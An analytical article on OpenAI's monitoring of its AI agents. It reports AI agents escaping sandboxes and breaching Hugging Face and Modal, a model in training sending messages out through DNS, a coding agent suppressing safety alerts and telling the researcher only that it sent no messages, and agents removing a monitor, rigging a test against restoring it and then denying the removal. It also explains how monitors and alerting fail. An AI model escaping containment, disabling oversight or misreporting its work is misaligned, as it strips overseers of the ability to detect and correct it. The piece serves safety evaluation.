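OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the July agents with its current monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes responders could have intervened "well before our models were able to access external services".

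The published dates leave some doubt about what these hours measure. The rebuilt server gave the agents internet access on 8 July, and they ran commands on Hugging Face's machines at about 17:25 on 11 July, judging by a time in one agent's reasoning. An alarm half an hour after they regained access would have come at least 64 hours before that, far longer than "more than 30" suggests. OpenAI may have dated the breach to 10 July, when an agent tested and shared Hugging Face credentials that it had found online. Or it may have counted from a later escape, in which case the alarm could have come after 9 July, when an agent took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform.

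A bigger problem is that OpenAI knew what had happened when it ran the replay. Its investigators had already tuned a monitor to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, and the company hasn't explained how far it kept that tuning out of the system it tested. Even if it kept all of it out, the replay covered only one incident, and a system that catches one such incident in 20 would still have a 5% chance of passing. OpenAI has published no independent validation of the replay.

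The replay also leaves out false alarms. A team would probably have taken the real alert seriously if it had been one of two severe alerts from the same monitors that week, but might have dismissed it among 200, as happened with a true alarm in June.

The replay also could not test how staff would have responded to the alert. 11 July was a Saturday. The July agents were running an evaluation, and under the October rules an alert from an evaluation pages people only in working hours. An alarm more than 30 hours before the breach would have come by Friday morning, when staff were probably at work, but an alarm on Friday evening might have waited until Monday. By Sunday the agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters.

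The replay still shows that the transcripts contained enough evidence for an automated system to raise an alarm early, and that the lack of monitoring was a serious omission. It is much weaker evidence about incidents that unfold differently or in which the model writes less.

OpenAI tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts as well as recorded incidents, and it audits current traffic. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, though OpenAI says this is partly because it had optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol. It gave no detection rates. METR and Redwood Research tested the version of the monitoring system in use before the expansion and found gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed.

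### A live escape in September

In September, the monitors caught an escape that OpenAI had not staged. A model in training was supposed to have no internet access, but it found that it could send messages out through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* attributes the opening to a misconfiguration. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going.

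This is better evidence than the replay, because nobody knew beforehand what the model would do or when. It also tested the response to an alarm. In June, a true alarm had not stopped any evaluations, but this time OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, after strengthening its containment.

But the escape happened in frontier training, where alerts can page someone at any hour. The response might have been slower at night during an evaluation like the one in July. Under the October design, frontier training also bypasses the probes, so outsiders can learn little from this case about how well the probes work. One detected escape is also not enough to estimate recall.

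An alarm 15 minutes after an escape can't prevent it, so OpenAI has also tried to make escapes less likely. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and that it has its strongest models attack the sandboxes to look for weaknesses. It also says the July incident showed why sandboxing alone isn't enough.

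### Agents that turned off the monitoring

Two weeks after the September escape, OpenAI's coding agents twice disabled part of the alarm system's monitoring while making routine software changes. OpenAI disclosed both cases in October. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates them to 3 and 6 October, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes how each happened.

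On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to create evaluation tasks from employee feedback in Slack, and told it not to post anything there. When the misalignment monitor in the agent's pipeline stalled, the agent considered whether the ban on posting also covered automatic safety alerts, and decided that it didn't. A subagent, to which it had delegated some of the work, agreed and warned against silencing the alerts.

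The main agent then reversed its decision and ordered the alerts suppressed. The subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists and allowed results to be saved only if the alerts were suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

Detection still worked here, but the alerts were not delivered. An operator who receives no alerts can't tell whether there was nothing to detect or delivery failed. Operators can catch delivery failures by regularly sending a harmless test alert and checking that it arrives.

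In the 6 October case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to copy an existing example's code for handling requests to a model, without changing the user's other tools. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it softened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example. Astra and the subagent then both took the phrase as permission to leave the monitor out.

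The new code had no monitor. The agents also replaced a test that checked for monitoring with one that would fail if anyone restored the monitor. Astra reported that the work was finished and didn't mention the change. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, P0, the only one that pages the security team immediately. Nothing stopped either run automatically. The ratings are understandable judged by the immediate damage, since no one's data leaked and no outside system was harmed, but an agent that removes a monitor also removes the chance to detect what happens next.

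OpenAI had seen several other cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. A company could therefore monitor all of its staff's coding sessions and still have unmonitored models running, because agents in those sessions had launched them.

The company has changed auto-review, which it requires for all internal Codex use, to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. Auto-review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, but it now has specific instructions about monitoring. This is a sensible place for a block, since holding up a change to a monitor does little harm and a person can approve the change if it is legitimate. Auto-review still relies on a model to recognise the attempt, and the model might miss a line such as "as appropriate", which doesn't look much like sabotage.

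OpenAI also plans to require a safety case (a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate) for each category of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. That would be a stronger fix, because a workload without a monitor would be shut down regardless of why the monitor was missing or how the agent had justified removing it.

It is still unclear why the agents behaved this way. In its December post, OpenAI says the agent in the Slack case took an instruction about messages to cover monitoring notifications. That explanation is incomplete, because the agent had considered and rejected this interpretation before adopting it. Astra's false answer to a direct question is even harder to attribute to a vague instruction, although Astra may have lost track of what its subagent had done.

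OpenAI wants to find out whether its models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". It plans to examine their activations, to restart agents from the same point many times and see how often they make the same choice, and to build paired evaluations. A pair might ask an agent to copy code that contains a misalignment monitor in one version and an ordinary performance log in the other. If agents left out the monitor much more often than the log, OpenAI would have reason to think they were trying to avoid the monitoring, whereas carelessness would be more likely if they left out both equally often.
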